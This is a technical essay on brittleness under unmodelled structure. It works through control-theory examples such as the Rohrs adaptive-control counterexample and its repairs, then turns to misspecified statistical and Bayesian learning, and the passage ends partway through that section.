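# Why systems built on fixed structural assumptions fail when they meet structure they did not model

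## What a model fixes in advance

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of making a physical system, such as an aircraft or a furnace, behave as its operators want. Statistical learning theory deals with drawing predictions from data. In both fields, someone usually chooses the form of a model, such as a straight line or a differential equation with two coefficients, before any data arrive, and measurement then supplies the numbers. A structural assumption is a choice about form that a system built on the model cannot later revise, while a parameter is a number inside that form, which the system may tune or learn.

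Real systems nearly always have some regularity that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce. Control engineers call this unmodelled dynamics, and the broader term "unmodelled structure" also covers learning. It is usually harmless, but occasionally a small or unforeseen departure from the model's assumptions causes a large loss of performance. A system prone to such losses is brittle.

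### Plant, controller and feedback

The plant is the actual system under control, and the controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into inputs to it. Most controllers use feedback, which means they compare the plant's output y with a reference value r and compute a correction from the error, r − y. The simplest feedback controller multiplies the error by a constant K, called the gain, so the input is u = K(r − y). With a high gain, a small error produces a strong reaction.

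To choose K sensibly, an engineer needs a model of how u affects y, usually a transfer function. If the input to a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time is a steady sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted in time. The transfer function gives the rescaling and the shift for every frequency. It is written as a ratio P(s) of output to input, where s stands for taking a rate of change. If the output obeys dy/dt + y = u, then (s + 1)y = u, and so P(s) = 1/(s + 1). Setting s = iω, where i is the square root of −1, gives the response at frequency ω.

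The system's poles are the values of s that make the denominator zero, and each pole p contributes a term e^(pt) to the response. The term dies away if the pole's real part is negative and grows without limit if it is positive, which makes the system unstable. A pair of complex poles produces an oscillation.

No such model is exact. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) say in *Feedback Control Theory* that an engineer always has to take a "leap of faith" in trusting that a design based on a model will work on the real system.

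### A neglected tenth of a second

A small example shows how far wrong the step from model to plant can go. The model is P1 = 1/(s + 1), and the plant is P2 = 1/[(s + 1)(0.1s + 1)]. The plant could be a motor that takes about a second to come up to speed, driven through an amplifier with a lag of a tenth of a second. The model leaves out the amplifier.

Without feedback (in "open loop"), the omission has little visible effect. After a constant input of 1 is switched on, the model's output is 1 − e^(−t), while the plant's is 1 − (10e^(−t) − e^(−10t))/9. The gap between them peaks at about 0.077, roughly a quarter of a second after the start, then fades as both settle at 1. An engineer with a slightly noisy sensor might well not notice the difference.

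Now close the loop. Putting u = K(r − y) into y = Pu gives y = [KP/(1 + KP)] r, so the closed-loop transfer functions are:

- model: K/(s + 1 + K)
- plant: 10K/(s² + 11s + 10(1 + K))

At gain 1 the model gives 1/(s + 2), with one pole at −2. The plant gives 10/(s² + 11s + 20), with poles at about −2.3 and −8.7. Both responses climb smoothly to 0.5 and never differ by more than 0.004 after the first second, so the model looks fine at this gain.

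At gain 100, the model gives 100/(s + 101), which predicts a very fast response with a time constant of about a hundredth of a second and no overshoot. The plant gives 1000/(s² + 11s + 1010). Its denominator has the standard form s² + 2ζωₙs + ωₙ², where ωₙ is the natural frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. If ζ is below 1, the response oscillates before it settles.

- ωₙ = √1010 ≈ 31.8
- ζ = 11/(2 × 31.8) ≈ 0.17
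- overshoot = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) ≈ exp(−0.552) ≈ 0.58

The output overshoots its final value by 58 per cent and then swings back and forth about five times a second. The swings take most of a second to die out, whereas the model predicted that the output would settle smoothly in about 0.04 seconds.

| Gain | Time constant predicted by the model | Damping ratio of the real loop | Overshoot of the real loop |
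|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 1.23 | none |
| 10 | 0.09 s | 0.52 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.01 s | 0.17 | 58% |

The plant is the same in every row. At gain 1, the loop responds on roughly the same time scale as the motor, which needs one second, so a lag of 0.1 seconds is comparatively short. At gain 100, the model predicts a loop that reacts in a hundredth of a second. That is ten times faster than the lag the model omits, so corrections are out of date by the time they reach the motor.

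### Good for which controller?

Whether P1 is a good model of P2 depends on the controller. It is a good model at gain 1 but not at gain 100.

The motor's loop at least stays stable. Åström and Murray, in *Frequency Domain Design*, and the textbook chapter that follows it, give a harsher pair: k/(s + 1) and k/[(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²], with k = 100. The two neglected lags last only a fortieth of a second each, and the open-loop responses are barely distinguishable on a graph. With unit feedback the model's loop is stable and the other is unstable. (Working through the stability condition puts the threshold at a k of about 84.)

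A model can also look badly wrong and still work well. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) takes 1/(s + 1) as the true system and 1/s as the model. Under a constant input, the true output levels off while the model's output grows without limit. With feedback of gain K, the closed loops become K/(s + 1 + K) and K/(s + K). At K = 100 their poles are at −101 and −100, so the two loops are nearly indistinguishable in practice. At K = 1 the same model is poor, because it predicts a final value of 1 for a unit step when the true value is 0.5.

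In control theory, the Vinnicombe metric measures the distance between two systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing how they behave under feedback. Åström and Murray report a distance of 0.98 for their nearly indistinguishable pair, and repeat Vinnicombe's advice to keep the distance below about 1/3. Applying the same formula to P1 and P2, with the gain counted as part of each, gives about 0.09 at gain 1, 0.44 at gain 10 and 0.82 at gain 100.

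An engineer needs a model to design a controller, but whether the model is adequate depends on the resulting controller. According to Gevers, until the late 1980s engineers usually ignored this circularity by fitting the best available model and designing the controller as if that model were the true system, a policy called "certainty equivalence". Later methods alternated between refitting the model on data from the running loop and redesigning the controller. Industry adopted them quickly, though the iterations do not always settle on a stable loop. The problem is worse for an adaptive controller, whose parameters change while it runs. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) attributes past failures partly to the fact that a model identified under one range of controllers may be invalid for the next controller the algorithm picks.

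### Noise, a wrong number, a missing piece

The example helps distinguish three things that people often call "model error". Doyle and colleagues write the real system as y = (P + Δ)u + n, where P is the nominal model, Δ is the error in the model of the plant, and n is noise or outside disturbance.

If the plant is exactly 1/(s + 1) and the only disturbance is the noise n, the noise adds an unwanted signal to the output. But the pole of the gain-100 loop stays at −101, so bounded noise cannot make the loop unstable. Δ is different because it multiplies u, which depends on y under feedback. An error in the output therefore changes the input, which then passes through Δ again.

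Suppose instead that the model has the right form but a wrong parameter. The true plant is b/(s + a), and the engineer has assumed a = b = 1. If a is really 2, the gain-100 loop has its pole at −102 instead of −101, which makes little difference. If b is really −1 (someone has wired the motor backwards), the pole is at +99 and the output grows without bound. A wrong parameter can do more damage than a missing lag. But unlike a missing lag, it can be corrected without changing the model's form, and the engineer will find the right value given enough informative data.

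No values of a and b can represent the missing lag. For any a and b, the model's closed loop is bK/(s + a + bK), which has a single real pole and so cannot oscillate. More data would only bring a and b closer to the values that fit least badly.

Gevers states the split for models fitted to data. Write G₀ for the true transfer function, G(θ̂) for the fitted one and G(θ*) for the model that the fit would approach with unlimited data. Then

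G₀ − G(θ̂) = [G₀ − G(θ*)] + [G(θ*) − G(θ̂)].

The bracket on the right is variance error, which comes from noise and a limited number of measurements and shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The bracket on the left is bias error, which arises when the chosen form cannot represent the system and remains no matter how much data is collected.

A cruise control model can be uncertain both in its parameters and in the dynamics it leaves out. Åström and Murray take a controller tuned for a car of 1,600 kg in fourth gear at 25 metres per second, and simulate it on a hill with masses up to 2,000 kg, three different gears and speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second. The same controller copes in every case, with a largest speed error of 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. These simulations vary only the parameters, so they don't show how the controller would handle the engine's combustion dynamics or a delay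 in the car's computer, which the simple model leaves out.

The modeller chooses what counts as a parameter and what as structure. If the modeller widens the motor model to 1/[(s + 1)(τs + 1)], the missing lag becomes an ordinary parameter error, with τ set to 0 when its true value is 0.1. But the real motor will have some further lag, or a flexible shaft, that the wider model also omits.

### The same line in learning

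A learner's hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world it can choose from, and it corresponds to the form of a model. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. The learner might be limited to rules of the form "tasty if the fruit falls inside this rectangle" on a chart of colour against softness. The positions of the rectangle's four edges are parameters, and the restriction to rectangles is the structural assumption.

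Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true description. In the papaya example, it means that some rectangle makes no errors. Misspecification means that this assumption fails, so every hypothesis in the class is false. Gevers draws the same distinction in control theory, between a true system inside the model set and one outside it.

A Bayesian learner also starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis in the class before any data arrive. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the total is 1. Zero times any number is zero, so no data can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero or was left out of the class.

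Even when every hypothesis is false, some are closer to the truth than others. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over p of log(p/q), where p is the true distribution and q is the hypothesis. It is the extra log-loss, on average, from predicting with q instead of p. If a coin is fair and a learner's only hypotheses are a 60 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of heads, the divergences are about 0.02 and 0.51 (in natural logarithms), so the 60 per cent hypothesis is much the better of the two.

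### Why not assume nothing?

Making the class enormous to avoid this problem greatly increases the amount of data needed. Suppose we want an error rate of at most 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If some rectangle is exactly right, the bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is about 176 papayas. They also describe the class of all predictors that fit in a C++ program of a billion bits as a fairly mild restriction. For that class, their general bound for finite classes gives about seven billion examples. The bound is log(|H|/δ)/ε, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε the error rate and δ the chance of failure.

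The no-free-lunch theorem shows that without restrictions on the possible rules, no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error rate on every task from limited training data. One version applies to any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels from a training set smaller than half the number of possible cases. For each such algorithm and training set size, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending with an error rate of 1/8 or more.

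To prove this, suppose the learner sees at most m of 2m cases, and consider every possible way to label them all. For any unseen case, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that case. The learner sees the same training data under both, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong half the time on unseen cases. These make up at least half the total, so its average error is at least 1/4, and its error must be at least 1/4 for some labelling.

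The no free lunch theorem gives weight to worlds in which labels follow no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) fairly objects that the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems occur in the real world, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning when the data are simple. This assumption of simplicity is mild and probably good, but it is still chosen before the data arrive.

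An ambitious attempt at a universal learner goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines what it achieves. One version predicts a sequence of bits with a weighted mixture of every probability distribution that a computer could calculate. If any of those distributions generates the sequence, the mixture's predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities. But no computer can calculate the mixture, and an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no predictor a computer can run has the same guarantee. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can calculate this sequence, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

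Every learner that can actually run therefore has some structure it cannot represent, and the consequences of meeting that structure vary widely. In the papaya problem, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the total error into approximation error, the error of the best rule in the class, and estimation error, which shrinks with more data. If the best rectangle mislabels 8 per cent of papayas, a learner with plenty of data will mislabel about 8 per cent. With the motor, a discrepancy of under 8 per cent in open loop became an overshoot of 58 per cent at gain 100. The controller's response to one output affects the motor's next output, whereas labelling a papaya does not change its taste. An adaptive controller can raise its own gain until it reaches the bottom row of the table, which is roughly the danger that the Rohrs counterexample made famous in the 1980s. Bayesian updating fails in other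 ways when every hypothesis in its class is false.

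## Adaptive controllers and the dynamics their models leave out

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, so engineers can use it when the plant's parameters are unknown or change. Aircraft drove the early work, because the effect of moving a control surface varies greatly with speed and altitude. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, call those years "the brave period" because engineers built and flew their ideas without analysis, sometimes with disastrous results. One of NASA's X-15 rocket planes crashed in the 1960s, and Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, counts instability of adaptive control among the causes.

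### The MIT rule

A common early design was the MIT rule, named after the university where engineers devised it. It uses a reference model, which is a simulated system that responds to commands the way the designer would like the plant to respond. In the simplest case the controller multiplies the command r by an adjustable number k and sends the result to the plant. The rule compares the plant's output y with the reference model's output yₘ and moves k in the direction that reduces the squared error:

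dk/dt = −γ(y − yₘ)yₘ

The constant γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast k moves.

For the motor with the neglected amplifier lag, the reference model is 1/(s + 1), which omits the lag. Under a constant command r, yₘ settles at r, and k then follows a linear equation. If the plant matches the model, the poles of this equation solve s(s + 1) + γr² = 0. Both have negative real parts for every positive γ and every nonzero r, so k always converges. With the amplifier's lag of 0.1 seconds included, the equation becomes s(s + 1)(0.1s + 1) + γr² = 0, and the system is stable only while γr² is below 11. At γ = 1, k settles under a command of 3 but oscillates with growing amplitude under a command of 4.

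A linear loop with fixed gains can't behave like this, since its stability doesn't depend on the size of the command. An engineer who tested the adaptive loop only with small commands would have had no warning. Anderson lists the "unpredictable failure" of the MIT rule first among adaptive methods that went wrong for reasons nobody saw at first. The derivation of the rule treats k as a constant when computing the gradient, which is reasonable only if k changes slowly compared with the plant.

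### Deriving the update law from a proof

In the 1970s theorists turned the procedure round. They looked for an update law that would make a stability proof go through, and the result was the modern form of model-reference adaptive control. The example that Charles Rohrs later made famous is a good one to follow. The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), or dy/dt = −y + 2u, and wants it to behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3). The controller repeats these steps continuously:

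1. It computes the input u = k_y y + k_r r from the measured output and the command.
2. It computes the error e = yₘ − y.
3. It changes the parameters according to dk_y/dt = γye and dk_r/dt = γre.

If the belief about the plant is right, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 make the loop identical to the reference model. The controller doesn't need these values. Let p and q be the distances of k_y and k_r from them. Substituting into the equations gives de/dt = −3e − 2(py + qr). Now define a quantity that combines all the errors:

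V = e²/2 + (p² + q²)/γ

The rate of change of V has a term −2e(py + qr) from the tracking error and a term +2e(py + qr) from the update law. They cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never increases, so no error can grow without limit, and if the commands are bounded, e goes to zero. This holds for any adaptation gain and any size of command, which removes the defect of the MIT rule. The proof doesn't show that k_y and k_r reach −1 and 1.5.

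The cancellation requires a plant in which a wrong parameter affects the error through a first-order equation, with no further lag in between.

For more complicated plants, the proofs of the period required the designer to know an upper limit on the number of poles and the relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros (the values of s at which the transfer function is zero). The designer could then make the transfer function from parameter mismatch to error positive real. A positive real transfer function never shifts a sine wave by more than 90 degrees.

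The quarter cycle matters because the update law multiplies the error by a signal and moves a parameter in the direction set by the sign of the product. That sign is right on average only if the error lags the signal that caused it by less than a quarter cycle. With a longer lag, the law moves the parameter the wrong way. Each pole that the model omits adds a lag that approaches 90 degrees at high frequencies. A first-order plant already comes close to 90 degrees by itself, so even a very small neglected lag pushes the total past 90 degrees at some frequency.

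### Multiplying and integrating a shared frequency

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, asked what the update law does when the condition fails. Suppose a signal entering the law has the form b + c sin ωt and the error is e = a sin(ωt + φ). This happens easily, for example when a vibration corrupts the measured output y, and therefore e, or when the command is at a frequency where the plant cannot match the reference model.

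The law multiplies the two signals. The product of two sines of the same frequency contains a constant, (1/2)ac cos φ, along with terms that oscillate. The law then integrates. The oscillating terms stay bounded, but the constant accumulates, so the parameter contains the term

(1/2)·a·c·cos φ·t

which grows for as long as the signals last, unless φ is exactly a quarter cycle. A bounded error can therefore produce an unbounded parameter. In the language of the paper, the update law is an operator with infinite gain.

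Rohrs and colleagues describe two ways a growing parameter can destabilise the loop. In the first, the controller multiplies the parameter by the signal again, which sends a sine wave of growing amplitude into the plant. If the rest of the loop delays that frequency by half a cycle, the delay cancels the sign reversal of negative feedback, so the wave returns in step with itself and the error grows too. In the second, which occurs at other frequencies, the output can look settled while the parameter drifts, until the feedback gain is high enough for the omitted dynamics to make the loop unstable.

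### The simulations

The plant in the simulations was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

and the controller was the one above, built for the first factor alone. The second factor has poles at −15 ± 2i, so it is well damped and about fifteen times faster than the part the designer modelled. Most engineers would leave it out. The parameters started at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which give a stable loop if they are held fixed, and the adaptation gains were 1.

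| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | output settles for a long time, k_y drifts, then unstable |

In the first run, the output and the parameters grew steadily and then the loop became unstable, even though the parameters were still well inside the range where the loop would be stable if they were held fixed.

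The last run is the easiest to check by hand. With no command, yₘ is zero and e = −y, so the update law reduces to dk_y/dt = −y² and k_y can only decrease. Let K be the feedback gain, −k_y. The feedback reduces the effect of the constant disturbance to y = 3/(1 + 2K), so K grows at the rate 9/(1 + 2K)², which keeps falling but never reaches zero. By this estimate, K reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. The published run covers 1,120 seconds and ends in instability. For most of that time, the output would have moved slowly closer to zero, and the controller would have appeared to be improving.

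Smaller disturbances only delay the failure. Both a and c in the drift term are proportional to the disturbance, so the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, and halving that remainder quadruples the time.

### Why 16.1, and why 17

Both numbers come from the denominator of the real closed loop. With u = −Ky, it is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K

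Setting s = iω gives an imaginary part of ω(259 − ω²), which vanishes at ω = √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second. The response there is real, and for moderate K it is negative, so the shift is exactly half a cycle. K appears only in the real part, so the critical frequency is the same for every gain. An earlier report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), gives a shift of 133 degrees at 8 radians per second with the starting parameters. This shift violates the quarter-cycle condition but is less than half a cycle.

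A cubic with positive coefficients is stable when the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here that means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K, or K < 17.03. The designer's model predicts a closed loop with a single pole at −(1 + 2K), which is stable for any positive K, so the model gives no reason to stop raising the gain. The update law reaches a dangerous gain by itself, whereas an engineer had to choose the high gain in the earlier gain-100 example.

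### Bursting

Drift sometimes causes repeated oscillation instead of destroying the system. An adaptive loop can run quietly for a long time, oscillate violently, recover, and then do it again. Engineers call this bursting, and it starts when the data don't contain enough information to determine the controller's parameters. Under a constant command, the Rohrs controller has two parameters, but the data impose only the condition that the output settle at the right value. On the designer's model, every pair with k_r = (1 − 2k_y)/2 satisfies this condition. Even a small disturbance can therefore push the estimates along this line without visibly changing the settled output.

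Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a very small example in discrete time. The plant is y(t + 1) = θ₀y(t) + u(t) + a. The controller estimates θ₀, but its model leaves out the constant a. It uses its estimate θ̂ to cancel the plant's own dynamics and aim at a target y₀, so each step multiplies any deviation from the target by θ₀ − θ̂. Deviations shrink if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

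The estimator can settle only where θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀. The output is then exactly on target, because the error in the parameter compensates for the missing constant, but the factor is −a/y₀. With a = 0.5 and a target of 2, the factor is −0.25, which is harmless at ordinary adaptation speeds. If the target drops to 0.4, it is −1.25, so the estimate drifts towards a value at which the loop is unstable, while the output shows little sign of trouble. Once the output starts to oscillate, the oscillation grows until θ₀y is much larger than a. The data are then informative about θ₀, so the estimator moves θ̂ back towards θ₀ and the oscillation dies out. With the output quiet again, the drift can resume.

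*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* generalizes this mechanism, showing that if nothing constrains the inputs, arbitrarily small disturbances, unmodelled dynamics or slow changes in the plant are enough to limit performance. The worst recurring error grows in proportion to the range of parameter values the designer allowed for.

The standard remedy is persistent excitation, which means keeping the signals varied enough to determine every parameter. A signal's order of persistent excitation is the number of parameters it can determine, which is one for a constant command and two for a single sine wave.

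### How much the counterexample proved

*Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, a 1982 conference paper by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, concludes that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence" in practical designs. The 1985 journal version is less severe. It accepts adaptive control where a stable backup controller or some other "safety net" is available, and it acknowledges that sufficient excitation may overcome some of the problems.

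Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and thinks it failed. Known relative degree and positive realness were sufficient conditions for the proofs. If they don't hold, the proofs no longer guarantee stability, but the loop may still be stable. The run with the command at 8 radians per second, for example, violates the condition but still settles.

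In a reply printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in the journal, Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" but argued that infinite gain did not explain the whole problem. He thought the main cause was poor excitation. The controller adjusts two parameters, but a constant command can determine only one, so the parameters drift along a line and, with unmodelled dynamics, eventually drift too far. A sine-wave command determines both parameters, and whether their values are safe depends on its frequency. Åström had already found in *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) that persistency of excitation played a major role in such failures.

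The numbers of the Rohrs plant support him. For a pure sine command of frequency ω, the real closed loop matches the reference model exactly when

k_y = −(548 + 28ω²)/458 and k_r = 3(259 − ω²)/458

At 8 radians per second this gives k_y ≈ −5.1 and k_r ≈ 1.3, comfortably inside the stable range. At √259 it gives k_y ≈ −17.03 and k_r = 0, which lies exactly on the edge of instability. The update law in the first run was chasing a match that exists only at the point where the loop fails. (The small constant in the simulated commands changes these figures a little.)

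Riedle and Kokotovic found the general stability boundary for slow adaptation in 1984, and *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gave a self-contained proof. The criterion multiplies the signal's energy at each frequency by the real part of H, the transfer function from parameter mismatch to error, and adds up the results. The real part is positive when the phase shift is under 90 degrees and negative when it is between 90 and 270. With one adjustable parameter, slow adaptation is stable if the sum is positive and unstable if it is negative. Positive realness requires every term to be positive, which is much stricter than necessary. The criterion also shows that parameters can drift under a persistently exciting signal, even at arbitrarily low adaptation gains, if too much of the signal's energy is at frequencies where the real part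 of H is negative.

Rohrs and colleagues argued in 1985 that excitation provides a margin for modelling error, but that the margin may be extremely small and the excitation must be strong enough at low frequencies to swamp the disturbances. An operator can choose the commands but has no control over the disturbances. Åström agreed that the excitation must be at the right frequencies. He suggested monitoring the signals and, when they carry too little information, either adding test signals or switching adaptation off. The two sides were fairly close by the end of the exchange, and Rohrs, Stein and Åström produced a joint report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

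Åström and Anderson were right that the counterexample isn't a reason to reject adaptation altogether. But it does show that the proofs guaranteed nothing about real plants, because every real plant violates their assumptions. Good excitation means excitation at frequencies where the model is roughly valid, so the designer still needs some idea of where it stops being valid.

### Repairs to the update law

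Several repairs limit how far or how fast the parameters can move. The Rohrs run with the constant disturbance is a convenient test for some of them. In that run, K grows at the rate 9/(1 + 2K)² and must stay below 17.

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, adds a term −σk to the update law, which pulls each parameter back towards zero. Drift stops where this pull balances the rest of the update. With σ = 0.01, K settles at about 5.8. With σ below about 0.0004, the balance point lies beyond 17 and the loop still fails. Leakage also pulls parameters away from good values, so it worsens tracking even when nothing is wrong. In one of Nguyen's examples, with σ = 0.2, a command of 1 produces a settled output of about 1.28, and a command of 2 produces about 2.18. A variant called e-modification makes the pull proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades as tracking improves.

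A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is smaller than some threshold δ. In the test run, the error is 3/(1 + 2K), so a threshold of 0.5 stops the drift at K = 2.5. A threshold of 0.05 would not stop it until K = 29.5, which is too late. To set δ properly, the designer needs to know how large an error the disturbances can cause.

Under projection, the parameters move freely inside a fixed region, and the adaptive law removes any part of an update that would carry them out of it. This stops drift regardless of the error. The designer has to choose a region that contains good parameters and excludes dangerous ones. For the Rohrs plant, the region must exclude gains above 17, a limit that depends on the poles the model omits. Even that may not be enough, since the loop became unstable in the first run while its parameters were well inside the range that is stable when they are held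 constant.

Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved how much projection can guarantee when the controller can measure all the modelled variables. Every signal stays bounded, from any starting state, if

4·β_m·β_η·θ_max·λ_max < 1

Here θ_max is the limit that projection places on the feedback parameters, and λ_max is the largest possible input gain of the plant. β_m depends on the reference model. β_η is the strength with which the input drives the unmodelled dynamics, divided by twice their slowest rate of decay. Fast, weakly driven dynamics satisfy the condition easily, but checking it requires a value for β_η, which depends on dynamics that are by definition not in the model.

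Normalisation divides the update by a quantity that grows with the signals, such as 1 + r². In the motor example, it replaces γr² with γr²/(1 + r²), which can't exceed γ, so any adaptation gain below 11 is safe for commands of any size. Normalisation does not stop slow drift, and the estimator in Åström's bursting example is already normalised.

Nguyen's repair, the optimal control modification, adds a term that limits the feedback gain of the Rohrs loop to 2/ν when adaptation is fast, where ν is a number the designer picks. The loop is stable when 2/ν is below 17, which means ν must exceed 0.117. At ν = 0.426 the loop has a comfortable margin, and its output settles about 10 per cent below a constant command. Nguyen points out that ν can be calculated, while engineers have to find the strength of leakage or e-modification by trial and error. This is an advantage, but the calculation uses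 the full third-order plant model, and an engineer who had that model could have designed an ordinary fixed controller.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Parameter drift remains a practical problem. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) studies an adaptive controller that damps vibration at the tip of a flexible beam fixed at one end. Once the controller had reduced the vibration, little was left for it to adapt to, so its parameters drifted and the vibration worsened again. A dead zone, which pauses adaptation when the error is small, works poorly here because an oscillating error passes through zero in every cycle, even when the vibration is large.

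Their solution is to keep a running average of the squared vibration and freeze the parameters while the square root of that average is below a threshold. In simulations and on the physical beam, the parameters stayed bounded and the damping lasted. The method needs no explicit model of the beam, but for a plant with one input and one output, the underlying algorithm requires knowing the relative degree, the sign of the leading coefficient, and any nonminimum-phase zeros, which are zeros that a controller cannot cancel without becoming unstable itself. Four decades earlier, Rohrs and colleagues had objected to the assumption that the relative degree is known.

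More ambitious work tries to do without known bounds. In *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) combine a dead zone with nonlinear damping, feedback that becomes disproportionately stronger as the plant moves away from its target. A single adjustable gain increases while the plant is outside a small region around the target and stops increasing inside it. They prove that the plant ends up in this region and that the gain stays bounded, however large the disturbances and unknown parameters are, and however strongly the unmeasured part of the system interacts with the measured part.

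The theorem's conditions are structural rather than numerical. The unmeasured part must be stable on its own, meaning that bounded influences on it have bounded effects. The unknown effects must also enter at the same point as the control input, so that the input could cancel them if they were known. In the theorem's equations, the input acts directly on the measured variables. The Rohrs plant doesn't fit because its hidden poles lie between the input and the only variable the controller measures. A controller that responds to trouble by raising its gain could push the gain past 17.

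Related papers extend the method. In the simulations of *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025), no drift appeared under a persistent disturbance of 2 sin t, and the controller used less effort than the alternative it was compared with. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) applies the method to systems in which the input reaches the main variable through a chain of intermediate ones.

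Other recent guarantees still depend on explicit limits. *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) combines a dead zone with projection to handle time-varying plants without requiring persistent excitation, but the projection still needs a region chosen in advance. *L₁-DRAC* (2025) covers random systems with uncertain dynamics and assumes known constants that limit how fast the uncertainty can grow with the system's state.

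*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers a very wide class of plants. It allows an unmodelled term of size up to δ(1 + |Y| + |U|), where Y and U are recent outputs and inputs, and guarantees stability when δ is below a threshold. A richer model, such as a large neural network, can make the unmodelled term smaller. But a deeper or wider network can also respond more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold and so reduces how much unmodelled behaviour the controller is guaranteed to tolerate.

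## Learning when the truth is outside the hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 30 per cent or that it is 80 per cent, and starts by giving them equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 30 per cent hypothesis by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 1.3125, which raises their natural logarithm by 0.272, or about 0.136 nats (natural-log units) per toss.

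The odds are about 4 to 1 after 10 typical tosses, 900 to 1 after 50 and 800,000 to 1 after 100. By then the learner is almost certain of something false, and its predictions have become worse. Before the first toss it averaged its two hypotheses and gave heads a 55 per cent chance, which is nearly right. After 100 tosses it gives heads a 30 per cent chance, and would accept 35 pence for a ticket that pays a pound on heads.

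The data suggest that the 30 per cent hypothesis is wrong, because 50 or more heads in 100 tosses would turn up about once in 45,000 attempts if it were true. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 50 heads are far less likely under the 80 per cent hypothesis.

### Where the posterior goes

The figure of 0.136 is the difference between two KL divergences. The fair coin's divergence from the 80 per cent hypothesis is about 0.223, and from the 30 per cent hypothesis about 0.087. In general, if the observations are independent draws from one distribution p, the law of large numbers gives

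(1/n) log(odds of q₁ against q₂) → D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)

The prior odds stop mattering as n grows because they are divided by n too. So with a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior (the learner's probabilities after seeing the data) converges exponentially fast on whichever hypothesis is KL-closest to the truth, as long as that hypothesis started with nonzero probability.

Robert Berk proved a more general version in 1966. Jin (2026) explains in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that, under this theorem, beliefs concentrate on the set of best-fitting hypotheses, but the theorem does not determine which of them the learner comes to believe. For the two-hypothesis learner, both hypotheses fit equally well if the coin's true bias is about 0.561. The log-odds then follow a random walk, and the learner swings between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

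Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the result in 2006 to classes that no finite number of parameters can describe. Their extension has two main conditions. The prior must put enough probability near the KL-closest hypothesis, and the class must not contain too many meaningfully different hypotheses, because in a very large class some bad hypotheses are likely to fit the noise by chance. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that theorems of this kind need substantially stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for a correct model.

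### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

Often the KL-closest hypothesis is good enough. If a learner fits a bell curve to lopsided data, the closest bell curve has the right mean and variance, so someone who only wants the mean will still get it with enough data.

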